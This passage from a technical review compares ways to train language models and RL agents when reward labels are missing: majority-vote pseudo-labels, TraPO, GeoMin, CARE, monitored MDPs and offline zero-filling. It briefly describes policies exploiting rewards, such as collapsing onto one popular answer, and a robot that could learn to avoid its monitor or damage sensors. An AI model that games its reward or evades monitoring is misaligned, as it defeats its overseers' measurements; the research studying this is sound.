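| 7 | 1 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.28 |

The vote reverses the sign for seven of the eight responses. A quality score may be too weak to correct this. If one of the correct responses is well written, with a quality score 0.2 above the group mean, its total advantage is still −0.3. Without the correctness score, its advantage would be +0.2.

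Scoring by vote share does less harm than majority vote because it preserves how close the vote was. The correct responses get an advantage of −0.03, which is almost neutral. Dividing by the standard deviation undoes part of this improvement, changing their advantage to −0.26, compared with −1 for majority vote after the same division.

Taking more votes helps only if the correct answer is the policy's most likely one. If the policy gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct one 40% of the time, a vote among nine responses picks the wrong answer 73% of the time, and a vote among 65 responses picks it about 95% of the time.

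Group normalization also gives weak majorities a surprising amount of influence. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) derives the advantage of a response that agrees with the vote, where f is the share of the group that does so:

$$\hat A^{+} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

If six of eight responses agree, each of the six gets +0.58. If only two agree and the other answers are all different, each of the two gets +1.73, although the vote is much less reliable. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives +0.25 and +0.75, which is the same ratio. The paper's remedy is to accept a majority answer only when the votes concentrate on it and the runner-up is well behind, and to abstain otherwise.

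When a majority vote accepts a wrong answer, the update makes that answer more probable, so it tends to win the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. Voting is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where the policy has most to learn.

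### Collapse under self-generated rewards

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, isolated the effect of wrong majority-vote labels by training three Qwen3 models in three ways: with true answers, with majority-vote labels, and with only the correct majority-vote labels. With all the labels, performance improved briefly and then deteriorated rapidly, whereas removing the wrong ones kept training stable. The labels' accuracy had already been falling before the sharp decline, as expected from the feedback loop.

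*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of different final answers in each batch fell as accuracy collapsed. Eventually the policy gave the same answer to entire batches of different problems. This maximizes the vote reward, because all the responses agree. It is also hard for training to correct, because the advantages are zero when a group is unanimous. Labelled problems don't help either if every response to them is wrong.

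How long a model can train before collapsing depends on the model and the reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that prolonged training with majority voting and self-certainty led to failures in every model tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which remained stable on maths with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues also describe early gains followed by limits, though they still see a use for such rewards in test-time training on small datasets. Even the early gains are hard to interpret, because they can come from spurious rewards or from test problems in the model's earlier training data, according to the literature survey in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026).

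In a mixed run, it matters whether the collapse spreads to other sources. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on programming and general knowledge before and after they collapsed in maths training. Models trained with majority voting scored about the same both times. The paper suggests that the policy had learned to insert a fixed wrong answer at the end while its reasoning stayed largely intact. Rewards for self-certainty or low entropy instead concentrated probability on a very small set of tokens, which could affect any task.

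Ye and colleagues used this difference between answer and reasoning to prevent collapse without using any true answers. Their method scores responses by vote share and excludes the answer tokens from the update, so the policy cannot raise its reward just by making a popular answer more probable. On Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 43.3% across nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for the best checkpoint of majority voting and 43.9% for training with true answers.

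Sometimes no prediction is better than a doubtful one. *JURY-RL* (2026) takes the policy's majority answer and accepts it only if it passes a proof-based check. When the check failed, giving every response a score of zero produced results 4.8 points higher than rewarding the majority answer anyway. With all scores at zero, the policy learns nothing from that problem in that step. *JURY-RL*'s own fallback scored a further 1.3 points higher.

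### TraPO: judging a pseudo-label by its history

These failures suggest using the labelled problems to decide which votes to trust. TraPO (Yang and colleagues) assumes that if the policy is truly learning to solve an unlabelled problem, its progress will resemble its progress on labelled ones. The procedure has five steps.

1. In every epoch (one pass through the training problems), the policy writes eight responses to each problem, labelled or not.
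2. The code records a pass rate. For a labelled problem this is the share of responses with the true answer. For an unlabelled one, it is the share that agrees with the current majority.
3. During a warm-up of several epochs, only labelled problems update the policy. The code still collects the pass rates of unlabelled problems, so each one builds up a trajectory, such as (0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75).
4. After the warm-up, the code computes the cosine similarity between each unlabelled trajectory and the average trajectory of a trusted set, which at first contains only the labelled problems. It selects the top 10% and any others above a fixed threshold.
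5. The selected problems join the update with their majority-vote labels, and their trajectories join the trusted set.

The argument depends on the warm-up, because a rising pass rate is weak evidence once the vote influences the policy. The pass rate also rises when training keeps rewarding a wrong majority. During the warm-up the vote doesn't influence the policy, so any growing agreement must come from what the policy learned on labelled problems. In a run with 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, extending the warm-up from two epochs to eight raised the maths average from 39.2 to 43.1.

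The similarity measure can be high even when a problem's agreement moves in the opposite direction from the trusted average. If the trusted average is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), a problem with constant agreement has a similarity of 0.91, and one whose agreement falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in equal steps still has 0.67. Both are above the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 that the team used. Yet lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced performance by 3.2 points in the experiments, so the printed formula may not be the whole procedure.

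Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its scores over six maths tests and over three tests of general reasoning. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, TraPO averaged 45.6 on maths and 59.7 on general reasoning. Full supervision with 45,000 labelled problems gave 45.5 and 57.3. They base their claim to beat full supervision with 10% of the labels on these averages. They also state in the abstract that TraPO won on all benchmarks, but in their results table it scored lower than full supervision on AIME 2024 and AMC and matched it on Minerva.

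The 10% is relative to the larger dataset; a quarter of the problems TraPO trained on had true answers. The team also acknowledges that longer training on a smaller dataset can outperform shorter training on a larger one, which would favour TraPO whatever the quality of its pseudo-labels. Comparisons with the same number of problems are more informative:

| Model and data | TraPO, maths / general | All true answers, maths / general |
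|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 1,000 of 4,000 labelled | 42.6 / 56.1 | 43.1 / 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepMath, 2,000 of 8,000 labelled | 38.7 / 52.1 | 39.9 / 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1,000 of 2,000 labelled, the rest not maths | 20.7 / 18.5 | 20.2 / 19.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 1,000 of 2,000 labelled, the rest not maths | 45.3 / 22.6 | 47.3 / 32.1 |

TraPO usually comes close to full supervision here but stays slightly behind on maths. It clearly improves on using majority votes without screening. In the first row's setting, adding majority-vote labels for all 3,000 unlabelled problems gave 39.2 and 50.2, slightly worse than training on the 1,000 labelled problems alone (39.4 and 52.1).

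### GeoMin: judging a pseudo-label by the policy's internal states

Many of the same researchers later concluded in *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) that TraPO wastes most of its unlabelled data. They reran it on Qwen3-8B-Base and found that 81.8% of the pseudo-labels it selected were correct, but that it selected only 12.3% of the correct ones available. Progress on a single problem fluctuates, so a problem's trajectory can differ from the average even when the vote is right.

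GeoMin instead uses hidden states, the vectors that each layer of the network computes while processing text. It takes the state at the last token of a response and keeps only its direction. On labelled problems, the directions for correct and incorrect responses separate into two clusters as training progresses. GeoMin fits a von Mises–Fisher probability distribution, roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere, to each cluster.

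In the first stage, only labelled problems update the policy. Problems whose correct and incorrect responses overlap in this space get three times the usual advantage, which speeds up the separation. In the second stage, GeoMin takes a majority vote on each unlabelled problem and computes a confidence score:

$$s = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \sigma_k\, d_k$$

The term d(k) measures how much closer response k is to the correct cluster than to the incorrect one, summed over the 10% of layers that separate the clusters best. The sign σ(k) is +1 if the response matches the majority answer and −1 if it doesn't. The score is high when the majority responses look correct and the others look incorrect. If d is +1 for every correct response and −1 for every wrong one, the example with 42 and 41 scores (−3 − 4 + 1)/8 = −0.75, whereas a correct majority would score +1. GeoMin fits two overlapping bell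 curves to the scores of all unlabelled problems in the batch and trains on the problems more likely to belong to the higher-scoring curve.

With true answers for 10% of the problems, GeoMin scored 47.9 on maths and 69.5 on general reasoning. Full supervision scored 46.7 and 70.0, so the claim that GeoMin surpasses it holds only for maths. TraPO scored 43.8 and 67.2, about the same as unscreened votes with the same labels (43.2 and 67.8). GeoMin found 88.5% of the correct pseudo-labels, a far larger share than TraPO found, and 89.5% of the pseudo-labels it chose were correct.

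An ablation reran GeoMin without its second stage, and so without pseudo-labels. Its scores fell by 1.7 points on maths and 2.5 on general reasoning. With the labelled tenth alone, it still scored about 46.2 on maths, only half a point below full supervision. The pseudo-labels therefore explain only part of how GeoMin matched full supervision with a tenth of the labels. The extra weight on overlapping problems may account for some of the rest, since the fully supervised baseline didn't have it.

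*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that implements both methods. It repeats the GeoMin comparison with a general-reasoning score of 69.0 for full supervision instead of 70.0, so GeoMin leads by half a point instead of trailing by the same amount. The paper also reports a business test, assigning credit limits to loan applicants, with 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples. On a scale where training on the labelled examples alone scores 100, unscreened majority votes and an entropy reward both scored 97, TraPO 111 and GeoMin 114. The absolute scores are not public, but the order supports the view that unlabelled examples help only after screening.

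### Choosing which prompts to annotate

TraPO and GeoMin take the set of labelled problems as given, whereas active labelling starts with unlabelled problems and selects the ones worth paying a person to annotate.

Wang and colleagues measure the value of an annotation by how much it would change the update. For each problem, their corrective advantage gap is the distance ‖A − Ã‖ between the advantages computed with the true answer, A, and those computed with the vote, Ã. When advantages are divided by the standard deviation, the gap in the example with 42 and 41 is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7 for eight responses. If no response had been correct, all the true advantages would have been zero and the gap would have been 2.8. Annotation is therefore most valuable when the majority is wrong but some responses are right, because the true answer then removes a misleading signal and supplies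 a useful one.

The gap depends on the unknown true answer, so the team's method, CARE, has to predict it. At each training step, a small classifier uses hidden states, response lengths and the distribution of answers to estimate the chance that each vote is right. CARE keeps the most reliable votes and multiplies their advantages by that estimated chance. For each remaining problem, a second classifier predicts how many minority responses are correct, which CARE uses to calculate the expected gap. CARE sends the problems with the largest expected gaps to annotators until the budget runs out, and drops the rest.

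*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) selects problems for annotation before training starts. Its method, PivotTrace, has the policy write one solution to each problem and counts the points where the reasoning changes course, which it detects from peaks in the attention they receive from later tokens. Many such points indicate uncertainty. After using 100 annotated problems to calibrate the scale, PivotTrace sends the most uncertain problems to annotators, uses majority votes for the middle group, and discards the problems the policy probably already solves.

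| Method and policy | Share annotated | Score | Random annotation, votes elsewhere | All true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 20% | 25.7 | 22.9 | 26.7 |
| CARE, Qwen3-4B-Base | 20% | 37.1 | 32.2 | 41.1 |
| CARE, Qwen3-8B-Base | 20% | 43.6 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| PivotTrace, Qwen3-4B-Base (maths / general) | 29.3% | 49.5 / 64.9 | 46.3 / 60.4 | 49.2 / 64.3 |

The two methods used different test sets, so their scores are not comparable. PivotTrace slightly outperformed full supervision only when it discarded 42% of the problems. When it kept them all, it scored 48.9 and 64.0, slightly below full supervision. The choice of problems still mattered, since about 4,000 labels chosen by PivotTrace gave better results than 8,000 chosen at random.

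Uncertainty alone is a less reliable guide. Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Learn More with Less* that classic uncertainty-based selection did no better than random selection in RLVR. They matched full-data results with 30% of the data only after adding a measure of whether the policy's uncertainty agreed with its errors.

In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, handling the unannotated problems well mattered at least as much as choosing which to annotate. A comparison run annotated the problems with the largest true gaps, which no real method could know, and used majority votes for the rest. It scored 39.5 on the 8B model, four points below CARE, which drops doubtful votes. The other selection methods also did better when they trained on annotated problems alone than when they added votes for the rest. With the 8B model, annotating a random 20% of the problems and using votes for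 the rest scored slightly lower than using votes for all of them (35.5 against 36.5).

### When labelled and unlabelled prompts differ

How well a predictor fitted on labelled problems works on unlabelled ones depends on how similar the two sets are. Yang and colleagues drew their smaller training sets at random from one maths dataset, so their labelled and unlabelled problems were alike. In practice, problems without answer keys are likely to be harder than those with them, and votes are least reliable on hard problems.

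Such a difference can make the selected pseudo-labels much less accurate even if the predictor works equally well on both sets. Suppose a filter accepts 90% of correct votes and 10% of wrong ones. On labelled problems, where 80% of the votes are correct, only 3% of the accepted pseudo-labels are wrong. On harder unlabelled problems, where 30% of the votes are correct, the filter accepts 0.27 correct votes and 0.07 wrong ones per problem, so 21% of the accepted pseudo-labels are wrong. A developer who checked the filter only on labelled data would underestimate this error rate by a factor of about seven.

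Active labelling can create a similar difference by itself. CARE trains its classifiers on annotated problems, which it picks from those whose votes it classified as unreliable. It therefore gets little feedback on the votes it classified as reliable. Annotating a small random sample of those problems too would show whether their votes are as accurate as the classifiers predict.

Yang and colleagues also tested TraPO across domains, with 1,000 labelled maths problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems from other fields. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using unscreened majority votes as labels gave 35.2 on maths and 45.8 on general reasoning, well below the 39.4 and 52.1 from training on the labelled maths problems alone. This suggests that bad pseudo-labels in one source can damage performance on another source with true answers. TraPO reached 41.0 and 56.9, against 41.9 and 57.8 for full supervision, which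 used true answers for all 2,000 problems. The Llama and DeepSeek runs listed earlier used the same mixture. TraPO stayed within a point of full supervision on Llama, but on the smaller DeepSeek model it fell 9.5 points short on general reasoning. In all three cases, the added problems had answers that a program could compare.

### Predicting one component among several

Nearly all of these experiments predict a single correctness score, mostly within maths, for models of up to 8 billion parameters. TraPO's runs use no format or length reward. Ye and colleagues' method adds a format score, but code can compute that for every response. No study here predicts correctness for one data source while a reward model scores quality for all sources.

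Adding a quality score would expose a problem with the way these methods screen pseudo-labels. *DE-Venus* writes the screening as a weight w between 0 and 1 that multiplies the advantage of every response to a problem, with w = 0 for problems it rejects. If the advantage also contains a quality score, rejecting a doubtful vote discards the quality signal with it, just as NeMo RL's loss multiplier does. A natural alternative is to apply the weight to the imputed component alone, after subtracting each component's group mean:

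$$A_i = w\,\big(\hat c_i - \mathrm{mean}(\hat c)\big) + \big(q_i - \mathrm{mean}(q)\big)$$

Here ĉ is the imputed correctness score and q is the observed quality score. Setting w = 0 leaves out correctness and keeps quality, while w = 1 gives the vote full weight. For the well-written correct response in the example with 42 and 41, the advantage is 0.2 − 0.5w, so the wrong vote makes the advantage negative when w exceeds 0.4.

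## Tests of ignoring, zero-filling and predicting in simpler problems

Small simulated worlds allow a more direct comparison of ignoring, zero-filling and predicting missing rewards than language-model training does. The experimenter knows the true reward at every step, even where the learner can't see it, and can measure how much each method hurts learning. Zero-filling does worse than a learned reward in one line of research, where the learner gathers its own experience, but often does better in another, where it learns from a fixed set of recordings.

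### Monitored decision processes

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner, or agent, takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize the sum of future rewards, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

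Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, added a monitor, a second process that determines whether the agent sees its reward. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. In a home with sensors, its state could be whether a sensor is on, and its reward could be the cost of running the sensor. The environment produces a true reward at every step, but the agent observes either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "no reward visible". Its goal is still to maximize

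$$\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\,\big(r^{\text{env}}_t + r^{\text{mon}}_t\big)$$

including the environment rewards it never sees. In their example, a household robot spills water while its owner is out. Nobody penalizes the robot, but the spill is as bad as it would have been with the owner watching. The robot should not infer that all behaviour is equally good when no reward arrives, and it should not learn to avoid the owner or damage the sensors. The model therefore covers unobserved scores but not inapplicable ones.

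In a monitored process, hidden rewards can leave several reward functions consistent with everything the agent could ever observe. The process is solvable if at least one policy is optimal under all of them, and unsolvable otherwise. If every reward is visible at least occasionally, an agent that keeps a table of estimated rewards will eventually find the best policy. This guarantee also requires a finite or countable set of states, unlimited exploration and a truthful monitor, which shows the true reward or nothing.

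*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the unsolvable case with three doors. The agent knows that one leads to a snake and another to gold bars. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The paper's solution assigns the lowest possible reward to anything that stays unobserved after enough attempts, so the agent takes the gold. This policy gives the best worst-case outcome, but the agent misses the treasure if it is behind the third door.

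Assuming that hidden rewards are high can prevent an agent from learning. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin at the far end, where the agent sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. Many exploration methods give untested actions a high estimated value, then correct it using the observed reward. If the agent doesn't press the button, it observes no reward that could correct the estimate, so it keeps collecting the nearer coin.

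Kazemipour and colleagues tested their pessimistic method on a grid where some cells had a hidden reward of −10. Over 30 runs, their agent learned to avoid those cells. The best earlier method kept visiting them because nothing corrected its random initial guesses about their rewards. The test favoured pessimism, since −10 was the lowest reward in the grid and the worst-case assumption was true. The method also needs separate episodes for finding visible rewards, because a purely pessimistic agent would stop looking for them. Its guaranteed limit on the number of poor decisions grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward.

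### The plant-watering experiment

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) compares the three treatments in a world with more than 10¹⁸ states, too many for a table. A simulated robot moves around a 10 by 10 grid with eight plants that dry out at random. Watering a dry plant gives a reward of +1, watering a wet one −1, and spilling water on the floor −0.2. At each step the robot can also ask to be monitored, which carries a penalty of 0.2 and reveals that step's reward.

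All three agents used the same type of neural network to estimate the long-run value of each action. The zero-fill agent recorded a reward of 0 for every unmonitored step. The "ignore" agent left those steps out of its updates. The third agent trained a second network on the monitored steps to predict rewards, and used its predictions throughout. The stated rewards show the problem with zero fill:

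| Action | True reward | Recorded with monitoring | Recorded without, zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water a dry plant | +1 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Water a wet plant | −1 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Move | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

Watering a dry plant unmonitored is the best action in the table, but a zero-fill agent records it as worth zero. The agent's recorded reward is therefore higher when it asks to be monitored, even after the penalty for asking. Averaged over ten random seeds, the agent with the learned reward performed best and soon stopped asking to be monitored. The zero-fill agent asked all the time, and the "ignore" agent asked only while watering.

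The rewards in the table don't easily explain how the two weaker agents behaved. The zero-fill agent should request monitoring only while watering, because monitoring a move carries a penalty of 0.2 and reveals nothing of value. The "ignore" agent never learns what an unmonitored action is worth, so it would more naturally be the one that asks constantly. The results would make more sense if the two labels were swapped. Either way, both agents kept incurring penalties for information that the agent with the learned reward no longer needed.

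After about six million steps, the agent that used the learned reward began to perform worse and to request monitoring again. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect a loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to adapt after long training.

### Overgeneralization and caution

In a second version, monitoring was automatic in the left half of the room and impossible in the right half. This made the problem formally unsolvable, because no observation could rule out that plants on the right should stay dry. The agent with the learned reward still watered plants about equally well on both sides. Its network treated similar plants alike, and in this room they did need the same treatment.

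The same behavior failed when the unmonitored half also contained cacti, which gave a reward of −1 when watered. The network received a different code for cacti, (0,1,1) instead of (1,1,0), but was never trained on a reward for watering one. The robot watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling call overgeneralization. A verifier trained on short numerical answers could fail in the same way on proofs.

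Their remedy makes the policy cautious where the reward is uncertain. They trained 500 reward models on the monitored data, each from a different random starting point. Models trained this way tend to predict similar rewards in familiar cases and different rewards in unfamiliar ones. The k-of-N method repeatedly draws N of these models and improves the policy's average reward under the k models that score it lowest. With 10-of-10, the policy is optimized for the average of all ten models, and with 1-of-10, for the single model that gives it the lowest reward.

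In the test, the monitored half contained both plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also contained new species with unfamiliar codes. The table gives the average number of waterings per episode over 30 seeds. The new species in the table has the code (1,0,0), the exact opposite of the cactus's code.

| Plant | Single reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
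| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New species (1,0,0) | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The cautious 1-of-10 policy watered the new species about a fifth as often as the policy based on a single model, but most of that drop also appeared with the 10-of-10 policy, which isn't cautious at all. The k-of-N policies also came from a different optimization method, which may explain why they watered ordinary plants more often than the single-model policy did. Comparing 1-of-10 with 10-of-10 is a fairer measure of caution, and it shows a 39% drop in waterings of the new species and a drop of about 12% for ordinary plants. The evidence comes largely from this one species, since the robot rarely or never watered the others under any policy. The single-model policy's average for this species is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

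### Zero rewards for recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and can't try anything new. The main risk is that it overestimates actions that are rare in the recordings, because it can't test them. Most methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.

Rewards are often missing from such data because a person has to add them. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compares using a learned reward with giving every unlabelled step a reward of zero. Zero is the lowest reward the task allows, after shifting the scale if necessary. The zero-reward method, unlabelled data sharing (UDS), keeps the unlabelled steps because they still show what each action leads to.

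Zero-filling lowers an action's average reward in proportion to how often its label is missing. It can therefore make the better of two actions look worse, as it did with the short and long programs earlier.

### Reward bias, sampling error and improvement

Yu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the performance J of the learned policy π. The comparison is with β, the policy that would reproduce the combined labelled and unlabelled data:

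$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\beta) - \text{reward bias} - \text{sampling error} + \text{improvement}$$

The reward bias is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\beta}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\,\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)$$

where d is how often each policy takes action a in state s, f is the share of those records with a label, and r is the true reward. The product (1 − f)r is the reward that the zeros erase. The bias is large when the learned policy gives up actions whose reward the zeros erased.

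The sampling error comes from having seen too few examples of what each action leads to. It is proportional to

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\frac{D(\pi,\beta)(s)}{n(s)}}\,\right]$$

where n(s) is the number of records of state s and D measures how far the policy departs from the recorded behaviour. Unlabelled records raise n(s), so a hundred times as many records cut this error to a tenth. The improvement term is the gain from optimizing the policy on the combined data.

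Zero-filling reduces sampling error by enough to justify the bias it adds in three situations. If labels are missing at random, f is the same everywhere, so the zeros don't change the order of the actions. If the labelled data are good and the unlabelled data are mediocre, low rewards for the unlabelled steps are roughly right. If tasks are long, sampling error outweighs bias because it grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), while bias grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

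### What the robots learned

The most systematic test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones. The data came from random, medium or expert behaviour. Scores are averages over ten seeds, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero reward | Zero reward, reweighted | True rewards for all |
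|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Giving the unlabelled data zero reward beat using the labelled data alone in five of the seven cases. The two failures have different causes. With medium labelled and random unlabelled data, the true rewards would have raised the score to 38.9, so the zeros caused the failure. With expert labelled and medium unlabelled data, the true rewards gave the same low score as the zeros. This suggests that the added data themselves caused the second failure, although Yu and colleagues attribute both failures to reward bias.

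The amount of unlabelled data also matters. When the labelled data was random and the unlabelled data was expert, filling in zero rewards scored 97.0 with a million unlabelled steps, 81.8 with 100,000 and 10.0 with 10,000. Using the true rewards still scored 71.9 with 10,000 steps.

The learned reward did worse than zero reward on Hopper, scoring 67.6 against 78.6 with random unlabelled data and 51.7 against 64.4 with medium data. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, the learned reward scored 0, while zero reward scored 82.7 on the medium maze. AntMaze is an easy case for zero-filling because only reaching the goal earns a reward, so zero is the true reward for most steps. In a version with several goals, fewer than 5% of the shared recordings counted as successes.

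Meta-World, a set of four tasks with doors and drawers, is a harder test. About 60% of the unlabelled data succeeded at the task in question, so most of the zeros were wrong. Zero reward still averaged 56.4% success, against 41.0% for the learned reward, 33.4% for the labelled data alone and 59.4% for the true rewards. On closing doors, however, the learned reward succeeded 99.3% of the time and zero reward 12.3%. When Yu and colleagues filtered the unlabelled data so that 5%, 50% or 90% of it succeeded, zero reward averaged 21.4%, 54.3% and 57.4%. Performance rose even though more of the zeros were wrong, because better recordings are worth imitating whatever their labels.

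The explanation for the weak learned rewards resembles the problem with wrong pseudo-labels. A predictor overestimates some rewards, and optimization steers the policy toward those errors, whereas zeros can only underestimate. The predictor's disadvantage depends on the number of labels. On Hopper, increasing the expert steps from 10,000 to 20,000 reduced the gap from 12.7 points to 2.5, with the learned reward scoring 96.7 and zero reward 99.2.

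Reweighting reduces the bias by giving more influence to unlabelled steps that resemble what a good policy would do. In theory, the bias is smallest when the data contain each action in proportion to the square root of its frequency in the labelled data times its frequency under the learned policy. Those frequencies are hard to estimate, so Yu and colleagues use a substitute called conservative data sharing. It subtracts the median value estimate for the labelled steps from a cautious estimate of each unlabelled step's long-run value, and gives the step a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the difference. Reweighting beat the labelled data alone in all seven Hopper cases and reached 71.2% on Meta-World. On a walking robot with rewards at every step, the labelled data alone averaged 927, zero reward without reweighting averaged 797, and zero reward with reweighting averaged 1,029.

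### Later theory on sharing unlabelled data

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, clarified what the unlabelled data contribute. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear functions of d known features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their method falls short of the best policy by at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{N_0C_0+N_1C_1}} \;+\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{N_0C_0}}$$

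where N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled steps, and C₀ and C₁ measure how well each set covers the best policy's behaviour. Unlabelled data reduce the uncertainty about transitions, the part on the left. They leave the uncertainty about rewards, on the right, untouched. Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, obtained the same division for a broader class of functions and tasks of fixed length.

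The method itself lies between prediction and zero fill. It trains several reward models and labels each step with

$$\hat r(s,a) = \max\{\,\mu(s,a) - k\,\sigma(s,a),\; 0\,\}$$

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the disagreement among the models and k sets the degree of caution. With k = 1, a prediction of 0.7 becomes 0.6 if the models disagree by 0.1, and 0 if they disagree by 0.8. Zero fill is therefore the limiting case for labels too few, or too unlike the unlabelled data, to support any prediction. Hu and colleagues report better results with this rule than with either zero reward or an unpenalized prediction.

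A method can learn from an unlabelled step without filling in the missing reward. *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates rewards only from steps with a visible reward, but estimates transitions from all steps. It applies this to choosing treatments for multiple sclerosis, where medical records contain a disability score for only some visits. Visits without a score still show how the patient's condition developed after a treatment, so the method can use them to estimate transitions.

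### Why the verdicts on zero fill differ

Zero meant different things in the two settings. In the offline studies it was the lowest possible reward, so filling in missing rewards with zero was pessimistic. In the plant world the lowest reward was −1, so recording an unmonitored mistake as 0 removed its penalty. Kazemipour and colleagues' pessimistic rule is closer to the offline zero fill than the plant robot's zero fill was.

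The plant robot also controlled whether its reward would be visible. Zero-filling made that choice affect the reward used in training, and so changed the robot's behaviour. An offline dataset is already recorded, so a policy cannot influence which recordings lack labels.

Finally, the plant robot could request a label at any step, so its reward model trained on the kinds of situation it later faced. The offline predictors had only 10,000 labelled steps, in some cases all from experts, and had to predict rewards for very different behaviour. The two sets of results on prediction are more consistent than their main findings suggest. The plant robot's learned reward failed once its labels no longer covered the cacti, and the offline predictor nearly matched zero-filling once it had twice as many labels.

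### Which assumptions hold for language models

The main benefit of zero-filled recordings does not carry over to ordinary maths or chat training. A response that receives one score at the end can be treated as a single action, with γ = 0. The sampling-error term in Yu and colleagues' bound then vanishes, but the reward bias remains. Even if each token is treated as a separate action, there are no unknown transitions to learn, because the next state is the text so far plus the new token. Agents that use tools are an exception, because the tool's reply is uncertain. But GRPO doesn't estimate transitions, so unscored episodes could help in this way only if the training method also learned a model of the environment or a value model that uses them.

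Much of the offline gain came from expert recordings that the agent could imitate despite their zero labels. In the runs described earlier, the policy writes the responses itself, so an unscored response contains no expert behaviour to copy. Fresh sampling also lets the policy find and increasingly exploit a reward model's errors as training continues. However, the developer can have new responses labelled and retrain the predictor, which is impossible with a closed dataset.

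In offline learning, a filled-in zero is compared with the labelled rewards of other steps, but under GRPO the zeros cancel out if the whole sampled group lacks the score. The plant robot's problem recurs when scores are missing for individual responses and the policy can influence which ones. If a verifier gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an ungradable response gets 0 instead of the penalty for a wrong answer, just as the robot avoided the penalty for overwatering.

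Penalizing uncertain predictions is the easiest of these ideas to transfer because it requires neither long tasks nor recorded data. Within a group of responses, the penalty matters only where it differs between them. If two responses have predicted correctness of 0.8 and 0.6, and the reward models disagree by 0.5 on the first and 0.1 on the second, the penalized scores with k = 1 are 0.3 and 0.5, which reverses their order. Training would then favour answers that are easy to judge as well as answers that are likely to be right.

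## How normalization changes the weight of the scores that remain

When a score is missing for a whole prompt, subtracting the group mean cancels its fill value. The missing score still has an effect, because many runs also divide by the spread of the totals, and a missing score adds nothing to that spread. In the running example, the chat totals range from 0.2 to 0.6 and the maths totals from 0.2 to 1.6. If the code divides each set of totals by its own spread, the same gain in quality raises the normalized score more on chat.

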